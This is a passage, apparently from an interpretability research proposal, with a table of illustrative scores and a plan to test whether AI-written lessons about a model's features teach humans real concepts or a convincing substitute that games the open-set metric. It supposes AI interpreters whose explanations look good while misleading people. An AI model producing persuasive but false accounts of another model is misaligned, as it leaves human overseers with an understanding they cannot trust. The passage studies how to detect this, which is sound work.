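| Lessons tried so far | Right answers on the open set | Sealed set, if lessons convey the model's concepts | Sealed set, if lessons convey a convincing substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
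| 10 | 75 | 58 | 25 |
| 150 | 95 | 85 | 5 |

In the last column, each improvement on the open set makes learners worse on the sealed set, so more experiments of the same kind would do harm. Nobody could detect this from the open scores alone, because they are the same whether or not the sealed scores fall.

The researchers should also run a second team of interpreters, scored on how well its learners predict when a chosen feature fires, on positions of any difficulty. These learners would then answer the same questions about the sealed set. To test the chain, the researchers could train five models of increasing strength and have each write the lessons about the next.

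If both teams' learners did well on the sealed set, and still did well at the fifth model, AI interpreters could probably extend human understanding with more experiments and a larger budget. If only the second team's learners did well, experiments would be enough to teach features, but someone would still have to work out how to ask a model a question in human terms and recognise an honest answer. If the second team's learners could predict the feature perfectly but still got the sealed questions wrong, people could have a correct account of when a feature fires without learning what the feature means for them, and more lessons of either kind would be unlikely to help.
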